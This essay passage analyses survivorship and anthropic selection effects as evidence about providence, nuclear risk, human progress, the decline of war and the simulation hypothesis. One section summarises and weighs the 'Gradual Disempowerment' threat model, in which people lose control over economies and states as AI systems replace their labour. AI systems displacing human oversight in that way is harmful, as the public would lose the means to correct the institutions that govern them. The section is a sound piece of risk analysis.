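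Whether survival is evidence of safety also depends on whether all planets face the same risk. The forum post *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* disputes the claim that surviving the Cold War is evidence of nothing. It considers a universe with both safe and dangerous worlds. If there are 100 of each, and people survive on 90 of the safe worlds and one of the dangerous ones, a survivor is 90 times more likely to be on a safe world than on a dangerous one. The same is true with a trillion of each, at the same survival rates.

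Planets seem to differ in how often large objects hit them. Ćirković reports that the nearby star Tau Ceti may have about ten times as much comet and asteroid material around it as the Sun. Our long survival is therefore some evidence that we live in a system where large impacts are rare. But the rate of vacuum decay is presumably the same everywhere, so survivors cannot infer that they live in one of the safer places. If the anthropic shadow is a problem at all, it is a problem for vacuum decay, and Tegmark and Bostrom's use of Earth's late formation remains valuable for anyone who isn't persuaded by Thomas.

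### How likely natural extinction is

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use how long humans have survived to put an upper limit on the risk of extinction from all natural causes together, including unknown ones. If the annual rate of extinction is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000, our species would have only about one chance in a million of lasting 200,000 years, so the true rate is almost certainly lower.

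| Record of survival | Annual risk almost certainly below | Annual risk probably below |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered a possible selection effect. If humans need a long time to develop science, any humans able to do this calculation would find a long past behind them. The researchers modelled this in several ways and found that it usually makes little difference. Suppose that humans typically die out within 1,000 years and that science typically takes a million years to develop. The rare humans who developed it would have done so unusually quickly, and would look back on about 1,000 years of history rather than 200,000. In the simplest model, the effect changes the bounds by less than a factor of two, however slowly science tends to develop.

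The bounds fail if science takes a long and almost fixed time to develop. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the pace of development evidently varied a good deal. Thomas thinks even the fixed-time case is not a problem. If science takes 200,000 years, then we can infer from having it that humans lasted 200,000 years, which is good evidence of a low extinction rate however we came to know it.

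Other species offer evidence that both sides can accept, because we would be here to study them whether or not they had survived. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Even the highest fossil-based estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals, 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, is well below their most cautious upper bound on the natural rate of human extinction. They also looked for signs that humans survived the Toba eruption in Sumatra 74,000 years ago by luck, since some researchers think it nearly wiped us out. Most other great apes show no collapse in numbers at about that time, so the eruption was probably less deadly than those researchers think.

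A low rate of natural extinction doesn't suggest that anyone is protecting humans in particular. Our survival so far is about what we would expect of an ordinary mammal. *Homo erectus* lasted much longer than we have and still died out, like more than 99% of all species that ever existed.

### Eighty years without nuclear war

Our ancestors did not have nuclear weapons, so their survival is not evidence of how dangerous or safe the weapons are. The relevant record begins in August 1945, after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

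Some people credit providence with the absence of nuclear war. General George Lee Butler, who commanded America's strategic nuclear forces at the end of the Cold War, attributed it to "some combination of skill, luck and divine intervention", and suspected that divine intervention had played the largest part. He said this in a speech in Montreal in March 1999, published as *General Lee Butler Addresses the Canadian Network Against Nuclear Weapons*. He may have been speaking loosely, but he was well informed. He had gone through the American war plan target by target and found 12,500 targets, to be hit by some 10,000 weapons. Every month he took part in an exercise in which the president had at most 12 minutes to decide how to respond to an attack.

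Most nuclear wars would leave people alive to discuss them, so a reply like the one Diagoras gave his friend, that we would not be here if there had been a nuclear war, is a weak answer to Butler. *Extinction of the human species* points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across the whole range of environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose for illustration that one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause human extinction. The chance that failure is seen (s) would then be 0.999. Even if one in ten did, the likelihood ratio of 9 in the worked example at the start would fall only to about 8.3.

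Survivorship bias therefore barely affects the evidence from the absence of nuclear war, but there is little of that evidence. If the risk of nuclear war is r every year, the chance of 80 years without one is (1 − r)^80. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 3.7%, so the record rules out a higher constant annual risk at 95% confidence, but very little else.

| Constant annual risk of nuclear war | Chance of 80 years of peace | Chance of war in the next 80 years |
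|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 8% |
| 1% | 45% | 55% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 95% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 99.98% |

An annual risk of 1% would make nuclear war more likely than not within a lifetime, yet 80 years without one would be only about twice as likely at an annual risk of 0.1%. The risk has surely also varied. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If he was right, much of the danger of the past 80 years fell within a couple of weeks, and the average risk over the whole period is a poor guide to the risk in the next crisis.

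The table also limits what Butler can infer. Suppose a divine protector would make peace certain. Compared with an unprotected world in which the annual risk of nuclear war is 1%, 80 years of peace favour the protector by 2.2 to 1. If the annual risk without protection is 0.1%, the ratio is only 1.08 to 1. Butler has strong evidence of protection only if war would have been very likely without protection.

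### Near misses and the "nuclear fine-tuning" argument

Near misses seem to show this. Butler describes missiles that blew up in their silos and threw out their warheads, and a B-52 that collided with a tanker and scattered nuclear weapons over the coast of Spain. He says that when another B-52 crashed in North Carolina, six of the seven safety devices on one of its bombs failed. During the missile crisis, American ships cornered a Soviet submarine near Cuba. Its captain is said to have wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo until a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, opposed it. In 1995, Russian radar operators briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack.

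Some people have used the history of narrow escapes from nuclear war to make a "nuclear fine-tuning" argument, modelled on the one about physical constants. They argue that so many escapes need an explanation. Deterrence and good engineering do not fully account for them, and a God who protects us from nuclear weapons is hard to reconcile with Hiroshima. But if there are many worlds with histories like ours, some will survive by luck, and most people will live in those.

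The last step relies on weighting each world by the number of people alive in it. Suppose that a nuclear war kills 95% of a world's population. If half of all worlds have had one, about 95% of the people now alive live in worlds that have not. Even if 95% of worlds have had one, 51% of people live in worlds that have not. A past without nuclear war would then be unsurprising even if nuclear war were very likely.

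The argument overstates the strength of the survivorship filter. A war that killed 95% of us would leave some 400 million people, who would know what had happened. Weighting worlds by their number of survivors amounts to setting s at 0.05 in the worked example, although the chance that *someone* would be left to report the war is close to 1. Even with s at 0.05, peace is some evidence of safety. Suppose 95% of worlds have a war under a dangerous system and 5% do under a safe one. The share of people living in peaceful worlds is then 51% under the dangerous system and 99.7% under the safe one, so finding yourself in a peaceful world favours the safe system by about 1.9 to 1. If we are entitled to use the more specific fact that *this* world stayed at peace, the ratio is 19 to 1.

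The argument also has odd results when applied to people of different ages. A woman born in 1940 was alive before the danger began, like the prisoner before the volley, so she can treat the peace as evidence in the ordinary way. Her granddaughter, born in 2000, might never have existed if war had broken out in 1962. One participant in an online discussion of *Anthropically Blind*, a post that criticises the anthropic shadow, remarks that the Cold War has "weird implications" for this reason. If this difference mattered, the two women could read the same history books and rightly reach different estimates of the risk. Schnall thought it bizarre that the prisoner and a bystander would have to disagree about the firing squad, and a disagreement between the two women seems no less bizarre.

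A simple version of the argument treats four near misses as tosses of a fair coin, which gives peace a 1 in 16 chance, or 6.25%. Nobody knows whether 50% is close to right, and even 6.25% would not be low enough to reject luck at the 95% level. Near misses are also ambiguous evidence. In North Carolina, six of the bomb's seven devices failed, which is alarming, but its designers had included seven because they expected some to fail. To judge how well such systems work, we would need to know how often accidents happened and how far each one went. We mostly have a list of the worst cases and whatever governments have chosen to release.

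### Protection or luck

A participant in the same discussion compares a hidden protector, called an "anthropic angel", with luck among many worlds. The example is a story in which a council summons a hero to a world that has already escaped disaster more than a thousand times. Both explanations fit what the hero sees equally well, so the hero must choose the one that was more plausible to begin with. Aerhien, a character who has observed her own survival 1,079 times, has a lot of evidence for the angel. By the same reasoning, people who lived through the Cold War would have better evidence of protection than people born after it. This difference should matter little for nuclear war, because most nuclear wars would have left plenty of people alive to report them.

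It helps to look at disasters too small to kill everyone who would report them. If a single warhead exploded by accident, it would be a catastrophe for one region, but nearly everyone else on Earth would hear about it. Butler says there have been dozens of serious incidents, but no accident has ever set off a nuclear explosion. Survivorship bias can't explain the absence of such explosions. Ćirković and colleagues mention a similar method for asteroids, estimating the rate of the largest impacts from the rate of smaller ones that observers survive.

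Engineering, luck and protection all remain possible explanations, and tests of the equipment could help to separate them. Suppose that a safety switch fails in one of every ten laboratory tests that imitate a crash. If the same kind of switch had held in all of 40 real crashes, the chance of this happening by luck would be about 1.5%. Engineers would first suspect that the tests were harsher than the crashes. But if they could rule that out, and the same thing kept happening with other equipment, Butler's suggestion would deserve more attention. If switches failed about as often in real crashes as in the tests, the results could be explained without a protector.

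Believers could also say in advance what a protector would prevent. We might have expected a protector who wanted to spare us nuclear catastrophe to act before six safety devices had failed, and before the bombings of August 1945. A believer can answer that the protector steps in only at the last moment, or only to save the whole species, but those details were added after looking at the record, so the record cannot support them. Waiting is a slow test, because another 80 years without nuclear war would again favour a protector over an unprotected annual risk of 1% by only 2.2 to 1.

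Even good evidence that something protected us would not show that the protector wished us well. According to the theory of deterrence, each superpower did not attack because it feared the other's missiles. If the theory is correct, the Soviet Union helped to protect American cities for forty years while aiming thousands of warheads at them.

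## Human progress as evidence that history serves human interests

Avoiding extinction is a low standard, so people who believe that history serves human interests usually point to how much better human lives have become. World life expectancy was 32 years in 1900 and 73 in 2023, according to Our World in Data's *Life expectancy*. It more than doubled in every region, and adults gained years as well as children. About half of all children used to die before the age of 15, and about 4% do now, according to Max Roser's *Mortality in the past* (Our World in Data, 2019). The share of people in extreme poverty was around 60% in 1950, according to the World Bank's *Extreme poverty*, and 10.4% in 2024, according to a World Bank update (2026).

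| Measure | Earlier | Recent |
|---|---|---|
| World life expectancy | 32 years (1900) | 73 years (2023) |
| Children who die before 15 | about 50% (most of history), 25% (1950) | 4% |
| People in extreme poverty | about 60% (1950) | 10.4% (2024) |

Progress has slowed lately, though the earlier gains remain. An estimated 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2024, according to the WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026). Such deaths have fallen by more than half since 2000, but the pace of decline has dropped by more than 60% since 2015. According to the World Bank's *Poverty*, the number of people living on less than $3 a day fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026, but the Bank expects it to rise by 2030 unless growth per person strengthens.

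### God, evolution or institutions

People who see a direction in this record disagree about its cause. In *Problems of Transhumanism*, Hughes (2010) describes the Enlightenment's faith in progress as a secular version of the Christian belief that history will end in the Kingdom of Heaven. Immanuel Kant kept some of the religious element, writing in 1784 that we may regard human history as "the realization of a hidden plan of nature" to bring about a perfect political constitution.

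Charles Darwin attributed progress to evolution. In 1859 he reasoned that because every living thing descends from ancestors in the remote past, no cataclysm can ever have desolated the whole world, and we may therefore expect a long and secure future. He added that natural selection works only for the good of each being, so bodies and minds will tend towards perfection. This is an early form of the Panglossian view that Bostrom criticises, and his criticism applies to the first step, because anyone able to read Darwin was bound to have an unbroken line of ancestors. Thomas Huxley, usually Darwin's ally, rejected the second step in 1888. He wrote that evolution adapts organisms to their conditions, and that those conditions determine whether the changes go upward or downward.

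Today people more often credit markets and institutions. The World Bank attributes the fall in poverty since 1990 largely to economic growth in East and South Asia.

The timing of the improvement favours this last version. Ancient Rome, medieval Japan and the pre-Columbian Americas had little in common, yet each lost about half its children. Child mortality then fell to 4% within a few generations, too short a time for human bodies to evolve much. Volk and Atkinson (2013) compared species in *Infant and child death in the human environment of evolutionary adaptation* and found that, even after hundreds of thousands of years of natural selection, human children died at roughly the same rate as the young of Old World monkeys. Sanitation, vaccines and antibiotics arrived at the right time to explain the change.

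European surgeons harmed their patients by bleeding them for almost two thousand years, and parents presumably prayed for their children throughout. Someone who believes that God works through doctors, and so credits God with vaccines, needs to explain why God waited so long to provide them.

### The children who died

Volk and Atkinson collected death rates from 20 hunter-gatherer groups and 43 historical populations. On average, about 27% of infants died in their first year and 47.5% of children died before puberty. They warn that the true rates were probably higher, because many societies kept no record of a child's death, especially soon after birth, and small bones decay faster than large ones.

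Roser describes a check that uses birth rates and population growth instead of graves or parish registers. Couples had many children, but the world's population grew by only 0.04% a year between 10,000 BC and 1700. At that rate, if couples had five children on average, only about two of the five can have lived to become parents. Wald used similar reasoning to work out where the missing planes had been hit, combining what he could see with something he knew from outside the sample.

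Roser roughly estimates that more than 50 billion of the about 117 billion people ever born died as children. Very few of those children left accounts of their lives, so nearly everything we read about the past comes from people who grew up. But the chance that failure is seen (s) is high here, because parents and neighbours usually survive a child's death, and demographers can estimate the deaths that nobody wrote down.

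Including the children who died strengthens the case for progress, since it shows that the past was worse than the survivors' records suggest. But it weakens the claim that whatever shaped history means us well, because more than two in five of all the people ever born died before they grew up.

Gregory Paul, an independent researcher, bases an argument against a benevolent creator on these deaths. He estimates that about 50 billion children have died, within a range of 40 to 75 billion, mostly from infectious diseases. His main target is the free will theodicy, an explanation many Christians give for why a good and powerful creator would permit evil. It holds that God allows suffering because people must be free to decide whether to accept God. Paul points out that a baby dying of smallpox cannot make that decision and will not live to make it later. Nearly half of all people have died too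 young to make this choice, which counts against the idea that the world exists to let them make it.

A theist might answer that God gives these children the choice after death, or takes them to heaven without it. But then it is unclear why anyone else needs to live a dangerous life on Earth first. Another answer is that people can only make meaningful choices in a world with regular laws of nature, and that diseases are a by-product of those laws. This would be more convincing if the laws made high child mortality unavoidable, but the same laws hold now, and 4% of children die. Paul also notes that a creator could have given children better immune systems.

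Paul grades possible creators from A to F, and he goes too far in giving ours an F. He reasons that child mortality was close to the highest rate our species could survive, which he takes as a sign of gross incompetence or even malice. But a species that lost many more of its young would have died out, and one that lost many fewer, with the same number of births, would have multiplied until hunger or disease stopped it. The historical rate is therefore what we should expect from a creator with no concern for us, and no special sign of cruelty. Draper makes a similar argument about the pattern of pain and pleasure.

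### Destroyed peoples and hidden costs

An entire people can also disappear from the historical record. Diseases that Europeans carried to the Americas killed most of the inhabitants. The last known member of the Beothuk, a people of Newfoundland, died in 1829, and there are no Beothuk historians to describe their people's experience of the nineteenth century.

Average life expectancy can even rise when a people is destroyed. Suppose two peoples of equal size have life expectancies of 30 and 40 years, so that the average is 35. If the second destroys the first, the average rises to 40 although nobody lives any longer. Databases that drop closed mutual funds overstate average performance in the same way. This effect cannot account for much of the modern gain, because life expectancy more than doubled in every region. No region was close to 73 years in 1900, so removing the others could not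 have raised the average that high.

The lost peoples do undermine the step from "human life has improved" to "history serves human interests". The people who suffered for an improvement were often not the people who benefited from it. An enslaved worker on a sugar plantation gained nothing from the wealth the sugar produced, and a vaccine does not compensate those who died before anyone invented it. The gains also remain uneven. INED's *All countries*, a table the French demographic institute compiles from United Nations data, lists life expectancy as 79.6 years in Europe and 64.4 in Africa.

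Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, argues that believers in progress make another kind of selection by counting the problems that technology solves and leaving out those it creates. If engineers invented tiny self-copying robots that could consume the biosphere, and then invented other robots to police them, historians of technology would record a triumph, even though we would be roughly as safe as before, at much greater expense.

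Verdoux's argument works better against lists of inventions than against figures for survival. Life expectancy is already a net figure, because it includes deaths from cars and pollution as well as lives saved by medicine. Verdoux also says that hunter-gatherers were remarkably healthy and had far more leisure than most of us. The adults may have been healthy, but nearly half of the children in Volk and Atkinson's hunter-gatherer groups died before puberty, so he is describing the survivors.

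He has a stronger case about dangers that have not yet killed anyone. Bostrom once listed 23 kinds of event that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Nearly all of them are products of technology, and before 1945 there were only one or two. We cannot infer the total risk from the number of categories, since one likely disaster matters more than twenty far-fetched ones. But such a risk does not lower life expectancy until the disaster happens.

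### Whether war has declined

War raises the same difficulty, because a few enormous wars cause most of the deaths, so it takes a long time to tell whether war has declined. A lasting fall in child mortality becomes clear much sooner, because millions of children die every year, mostly in separate events.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence of many kinds has fallen. His evidence includes the "long peace", the near-absence of wars between great powers or between developed countries since 1945. He favors the explanation that empathy, self-control and reason have increasingly prevailed over our more violent impulses.

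In *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb reply that Pinker explains the decline without first establishing that there was one. They cite the historian Henry Buckle, who wrote in 1858 that war was steadily dying out in Europe. Buckle also credited moral feeling, but the following century was the deadliest in history.

Cirillo and Taleb compiled data on 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years. Half killed 40,000 people or fewer, but the average is over a million because the largest wars dominate it. A sample of such events usually underestimates the true average, since the worst ones are rare and may not have happened yet. To correct for this, they use a method from *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015), which also accounts for the fact that no war can kill more people than are alive. Scaled to today's population,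 conflicts with more than a million deaths killed 3.95 million people on average, but Cirillo and Taleb estimate the true average at 6.21 million.

On the same scale, conflicts that killed at least 20 million people were also far apart, at 73 years on average. If they occur at random and at a constant rate, the chance of going 80 years without one, as we have, is e^(−80/73), or 33%. That chance would fall to 5% only after about 219 years.

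This does not show that the risk has stayed the same. If it had halved in 1945, the chance of 80 peaceful years would be 58%, about 1.7 times the chance under an unchanged risk. The peace is therefore weak evidence of a decline. Cirillo and Taleb conclude only that "we cannot say".

Some other criticisms concern choices by Pinker that make the past look bloodier. He treats the Mongol invasions as one event, though they lasted more than a century and historians divide them into anywhere from 12 to 55 conflicts. He also uses an estimate of 36 million deaths for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, when the true figure may have been 13 million.

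The gaps in the record have the opposite effect. Cirillo and Taleb could find no data on wars in the Americas or Australia before Europeans arrived. Adding these wars would make the past look more violent and strengthen Pinker's case. Cirillo and Taleb also warn that the record depends on our survival, because a nuclear war in 1960 would have prevented the discussion. Most nuclear wars would leave people alive to count the dead, so this survival bias is probably minor compared with the shortage of data.

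The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested the long peace with a narrower set of wars, the 95 between states from 1823 to 2003. A new one began every 1.91 years on average, and the deadliest killed 16.6 million people in battle, according to Clauset's follow-up chapter, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) uses models in which the underlying risk of war never changes to simulate histories. Neither peaceful periods like the one since 1945 nor violent periods like the three decades before it were unusual in these histories. The peace would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend.

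The risk may have fallen, but Clauset's result limits by how much. He also doubts that anyone controls the international system's long-term course. He wrote that human agency matters in particular wars, but that the system "evidently moderates" how much individuals or coalitions can change that course (quoted in University of Colorado Boulder, 2018).

Pinker had already responded in 2012 to an earlier essay by Taleb (This View of Life, 2012). In *Fooled by Belligerence*, he says that the long peace is a fact about the past, and that he repeatedly denied in his book that it must continue and discussed survivorship bias there in some detail. He also cites evidence beyond the dates of wars. Developed countries have cut conscription and the share of income they spend on their armed forces, and they no longer plan for war with one another. Scholars noticed many of these changes more than thirty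 years before he wrote, so they did not go looking for them to explain a long run of luck.

This is a good answer to a test like Clauset's, which uses only the timing and size of wars. An engineer can learn that a bridge has become safer by inspecting its new supports, without waiting a century to see whether it falls. But supports can weaken, and one that Pinker listed was the near-disappearance of territorial conquest. Russia has since annexed parts of Ukraine, prompting many European governments to resume planning for war.

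Pinker accepts that the worst imaginable war would now do more damage than any past war, so he does not say that the world is safer overall. The economist Michael Spagat adds that much of Pinker's book would stand even without the decline of war, because it also covers other kinds of violence. Spagat thinks the different kinds are probably related, though nobody expects a single bad year to bring back human sacrifice.

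### Russell's chicken and Taleb's turkey

Even a well-established trend may be weak evidence about its cause. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell describes a chicken whose owner feeds it every day of its life and finally wrings its neck. In Nassim Taleb's *The Black Swan* (2007), a butcher feeds a turkey for a thousand days. Each meal makes the turkey more confident that people care about turkeys, so its confidence is highest just before the butcher kills it for Thanksgiving.

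Suppose the turkey knows that a butcher would wait until day 1,000 to kill it, when it is fat enough to sell. Whether its keeper is a kind farmer or a butcher, it will be fed on each of the first 999 days. Each meal therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and so do all 999 together. If the turkey began by thinking the two equally probable, it should still think so on the evening of day 999, and should see an even chance of dying in the morning.

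The turkey does learn something from surviving if the butcher might have killed it earlier, for example on a day chosen at random from the first 1,000.

| Days survived | Probability that the farmer is kind | Chance of death the next day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.05% |
| 500 | 67% | 0.07% |
| 900 | 91% | 0.09% |
| 999 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The turkey now has a good reason to become more confident that the farmer is kind, since most butchers would have killed it by then. But its chance of being killed the next day doubles over the same period, because a butcher who has waited this long has few days left to choose from. And if the turkey assumes that butchers pick a random date, when in fact they wait for a bird to reach full weight, it will be 99.9% sure of the farmer's kindness on the day before it dies.

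A turkey that infers from its meals that its owner is benevolent may be wrong, but not because of survivorship bias, since its record of meals is complete. A butcher would also treat the turkey well as long as doing so was profitable. The turkey's treatment can therefore help it tell the two kinds of owner apart only on days when a butcher would have had a reason to stop. The turkey could also learn from what happened to last year's flock, but humanity has no comparable earlier group to examine.

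### Labour and consent

A believer in progress can point out that no one is raising humanity the way a farmer raises animals for slaughter. Much of what markets and governments do is the unplanned result of many people's decisions. But these institutions could still have served us for reasons that will not last. Employers needed healthy and literate workers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. If those needs produced much of the progress of the past two centuries, that progress does not show that the same institutions would look after people they didn't need.

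Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures have stayed roughly in line with human interests partly because they could not run without people. Voting and consumer choice give people some explicit control. People have also had influence because they were needed, since workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues expect both kinds of influence to weaken as AI systems take over more of this work. Each firm or government would hand over one task at a time because its competitors were doing the same, and people might eventually find that they could no longer change course, even if no AI system had seized power.

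The historical evidence for the argument is mixed, because being needed seems to protect people mainly when they are also able to refuse. After the Black Death, the shortage of workers helped to raise wages in England, even though Parliament tried to hold them down. In much of eastern Europe, landlords later responded to scarce labour by tying peasants more firmly to the land. Slaveholders also needed labour, and they extracted it by force. Being needed didn't protect the chicken in Russell's example either, since the farmer who fed it eventually killed it.

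Governments that live on oil revenue offer a rough test, since they depend less on their citizens' taxes. Many are autocracies, which fits the argument. Norway is an exception, perhaps because it was already a democracy when it found oil. That suggests institutions can keep serving people after the need for their labour or taxes has declined, at least for several decades and in a country where most people still work.

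Critics of Kulveit and colleagues give more weight to exceptions such as retired people, many of whom live well on pensions and investments without doing paid work. They argue that if AI systems did what their owners asked, everyone might live this way, and people could use their own AI systems to monitor governments and firms. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that property and votes would be enough to protect people, because the same pressures would be changing courts, legislatures and public opinion. The example of pensioners does not settle the matter, because pensioners can vote and the workers who pay for their pensions expect to retire themselves.

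One test of goodwill is how people have treated those from whom they needed nothing. Donors who pay to vaccinate infants in distant countries depend on neither the infants' work nor their votes. Their payments are better evidence of goodwill than wages are, even though some governments give aid for diplomatic reasons. The WHO reports that programmes for mothers and children are under growing pressure as development funding changes, although a dollar invested in child survival can return up to twenty dollars.

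## Good and bad in a simulated world

Employers and governments may look after people because they need them, and a creator could have the same reason. According to the simulation hypothesis, we live in a computer simulation, and whoever runs it made our world for purposes of their own. *The real advantages of the simulation solution* (Crummett, 2020) summarises the best-known argument for taking this seriously, which Nick Bostrom gave in 2003. A technologically mature civilisation could easily run huge numbers of simulations of people like its ancestors. If such simulated people would be conscious, one of three things is true: almost no civilisations reach that stage, those that do have little interest in running such simulations, or most people with experiences like ours live in one.

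Facal (2024), in *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, quotes a rough calculation by the philosopher David Chalmers. If one in ten unsimulated populations creates 1,000 simulated populations of the same size, simulated people outnumber unsimulated people by 100 to 1. Chalmers puts the chance that we live in a simulation at 25% or more. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, puts it between 0.1% and 1%.

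A simulator might be able to delete or rewind our world and still be, in Schwitzgebel's words, "some foolish adolescent gamer living in their parents' basement". Simulators could have budgets, employers and deadlines. They might run simulations for knowledge or entertainment, as people do now.

### Worlds that nobody left running

A simulator can choose which worlds to keep running, unlike the storms that determined which sailors could leave pictures at Samothrace. The chance that failure is seen (s) therefore depends on the simulator's motives. Facal suggests that kind simulators would make simulations stop automatically if suffering became unbearable. An indifferent simulator might also delete failing worlds, because a dead civilisation produces no more data.

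In the worked example at the start (0.9 for a benevolent maker, 0.1 for an indifferent one), suppose that simulators delete nine in ten bad worlds before anyone inside can assess their world. The table assumes that a witness exists.

| Who deletes bad worlds | A good world favours benevolence by | A bad world favours indifference by |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Only benevolent simulators | 9.9 to 1 | 82 to 1 |
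| Only indifferent simulators | 1.7 to 1 | 4.7 to 1 |
| Both | 1.9 to 1 | 43 to 1 |

The survivorship objection works only if indifferent simulators delete worlds that turn out badly. If only benevolent simulators delete them, a good world is slightly better evidence of benevolence than it would be if no simulator deleted any. To correct for these deletions, we would have to know how each kind of simulator behaves, and we have never observed one.

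Some people worry that simulators would end a world whose inhabitants discovered the truth. Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) responds to a New York Times article that advised against testing the hypothesis for this reason, and points out that the simulators could notice our discovery only if they were monitoring us. Bostrom's argument has been in print for more than twenty years and our world is still running. Nobody could have observed a shutdown, but many of us were alive before the argument was published, like the prisoner before the firing squad fired. Our survival is therefore some evidence that simulators don't end worlds merely because people discuss simulation, though they might respond differently to a proof.

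### Schwitzgebel's two worries

Schwitzgebel's first worry is that much of our past may never have happened. A simulation could have begun on 1 April 2024 with fossils, old buildings and memories of childhood already in place. The filters in the earlier cases removed failures from a record, but a simulator could also add successes that never occurred. Schwitzgebel expects small or brief simulations to take fewer resources to run than large ones. If we live in a simulation, he thinks there is a substantial chance that ours is small or brief, though he doesn't say whether that chance is 10%, 50% or 90%. We would then have "excellent reason to doubt that there will be a tomorrow".

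In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers (2024) replies that the simulators would have to generate any false memories. Suppose they built only New York, and Chalmers remembers a long video call with Schwitzgebel in California. To produce Schwitzgebel's half of the call, they would need something close to a full simulation of him, and then of the people he has dealt with. Chalmers also argues that even if there are a million one-person simulations for every simulation with a billion people, a thousand times as many people live in the large ones. He still allows a probability of about one in ten that a simulation containing us would be small, so he and Schwitzgebel do not differ much on this point.

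A large simulation with a real past could also end suddenly if the simulators were running it to answer a question and had just got the answer. Its long history would then be no better a guide to the future than the chicken's meals were.

Schwitzgebel's second worry applies even if our world is large and stable. Either the simulators can't prevent the bad things that happen, or they prefer not to. He doubts that beings able to create a world would have been unable to give Hitler a heart attack, so he thinks they probably prefer not to. They might be gamers who enjoy our wars, scientists who see us as laboratory animals, or artists whose work requires atrocities. In his view, their choice not to intervene would make our world worse than an unsimulated one with the same suffering, just as a child's death from neglect is worse than the same death from an unforeseeable accident.

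Chalmers replies that the difficulty arises for any creator, and that the usual defences of God, such as that the good in our world might outweigh the evil, are about as convincing when applied to a simulator. He suspects that if we have a creator, it is "at best morally imperfect". But he is not sure we should hope there is no creator, because we already know about the suffering, and an imperfect creator might still provide an afterlife.

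A creator's failure to intervene is stronger evidence against benevolence than for cruelty. If researchers simulated the twentieth century to learn how it would turn out, they could not stop Hitler without spoiling the result. They would be callous, but they would not necessarily want anyone to suffer. An all-knowing God would not have the same excuse, because God would already know the result.

### Blaming the simulators for natural evil

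Dainton, in *Natural evil*, uses the simulators' bad character to defend God. The free will theodicy may account for murder and war, but not for earthquakes or childhood cancer. Dainton argues that if we live in a simulation, these also result from the free choices of whoever set up our world. He compares the amount of disease in our world to the amount of violence in the *Grand Theft Auto* video games. In both cases the designers are at fault. On this view, God created only the ground level of reality, which may contain far less natural evil. The idea has a precedent in the second-century Gnostic Basilides, who placed our world at the bottom of 365 heavens, each made by lesser beings than the one above.

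Other theists have blamed demons for natural disasters such as earthquakes. Dainton objects that science leaves no room for this, since we know that moving tectonic plates cause earthquakes. Crummett thinks this objection misses the best version of the view, on which demons corrupted the laws of nature long ago and earthquakes followed naturally from those laws.

Crummett offers a different objection to the demons, based on fine-tuning. If the laws are a compromise between angels who wanted no suffering and demons who wanted more, it is surprising that they permit life. He imagines two people fighting over a radio with twelve dials, each with a hundred settings. Only about five combinations pick up a station, and these are far apart. One of the two might win, but the struggle is very unlikely to end on a station that neither wanted. This problem does not arise if a simulator designed the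 laws alone. Crummett adds that the simulators may have been reckless rather than malicious, if they went ahead knowing there was some chance we would be conscious. He claims that blaming simulators has serious advantages over blaming demons, but not that it is the best explanation overall.

Dainton's proposal protects belief in a good God, but it weakens the argument from good outcomes. If the simulators chose the settings that give children cancer, they also chose the ones that give us music and mild springs. Neither the good nor the bad in our world would then be much evidence about the God who made the simulators' world.

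### Whether kind civilisations would make our world

Facal draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that the evil in our world is evidence against the simulation hypothesis. He argues that only a cooperative civilisation could build a simulation on this scale. Cooperative species have to treat their partners well, and over time they extend moral concern to more kinds of beings, as humans have done by abolishing slavery and giving animals some legal protection. Simulators would therefore probably care about the conscious beings in their simulations. They would also know and control almost everything in our world. Since our world contains pointless suffering, it is probably not a simulation.

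Dainton and Facal disagree because they compare the simulation hypothesis with different alternatives. Dainton's argument is addressed to people already convinced that God exists, so the alternative is a world that a good God made directly. Facal's argument is not limited to those people, and its alternative is a world without any creator. Suppose a simulated world has a 20% chance of containing as much natural evil as ours. If the chance is perhaps 1% in a world God made directly, the evil favours a simulation over that world by 20 to 1. If such evil is almost certain in a world without a creator, it favours that world over a simulation by 5 to 1.

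Facal considers several ways to reconcile kind civilisations with our suffering. A lone criminal might have made our world, though he doubts one person would have the resources. Our suffering might teach the simulators how to prevent a pandemic of their own. Or a thousand of our years might last one second for them, so they haven't yet had time to stop it. He replies that each added detail makes the hypothesis less probable.

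That is true, but a few exceptions could be enough if each made many worlds. If scruples prevented 99% of the simulations in Chalmers's calculation, there would be as many simulated people as unsimulated ones, and we would still have an even chance of being in a simulation. The blogger Philosophy Bear makes a similar point in reply to a commenter who thought ethical civilisations would refuse to run worlds like ours.

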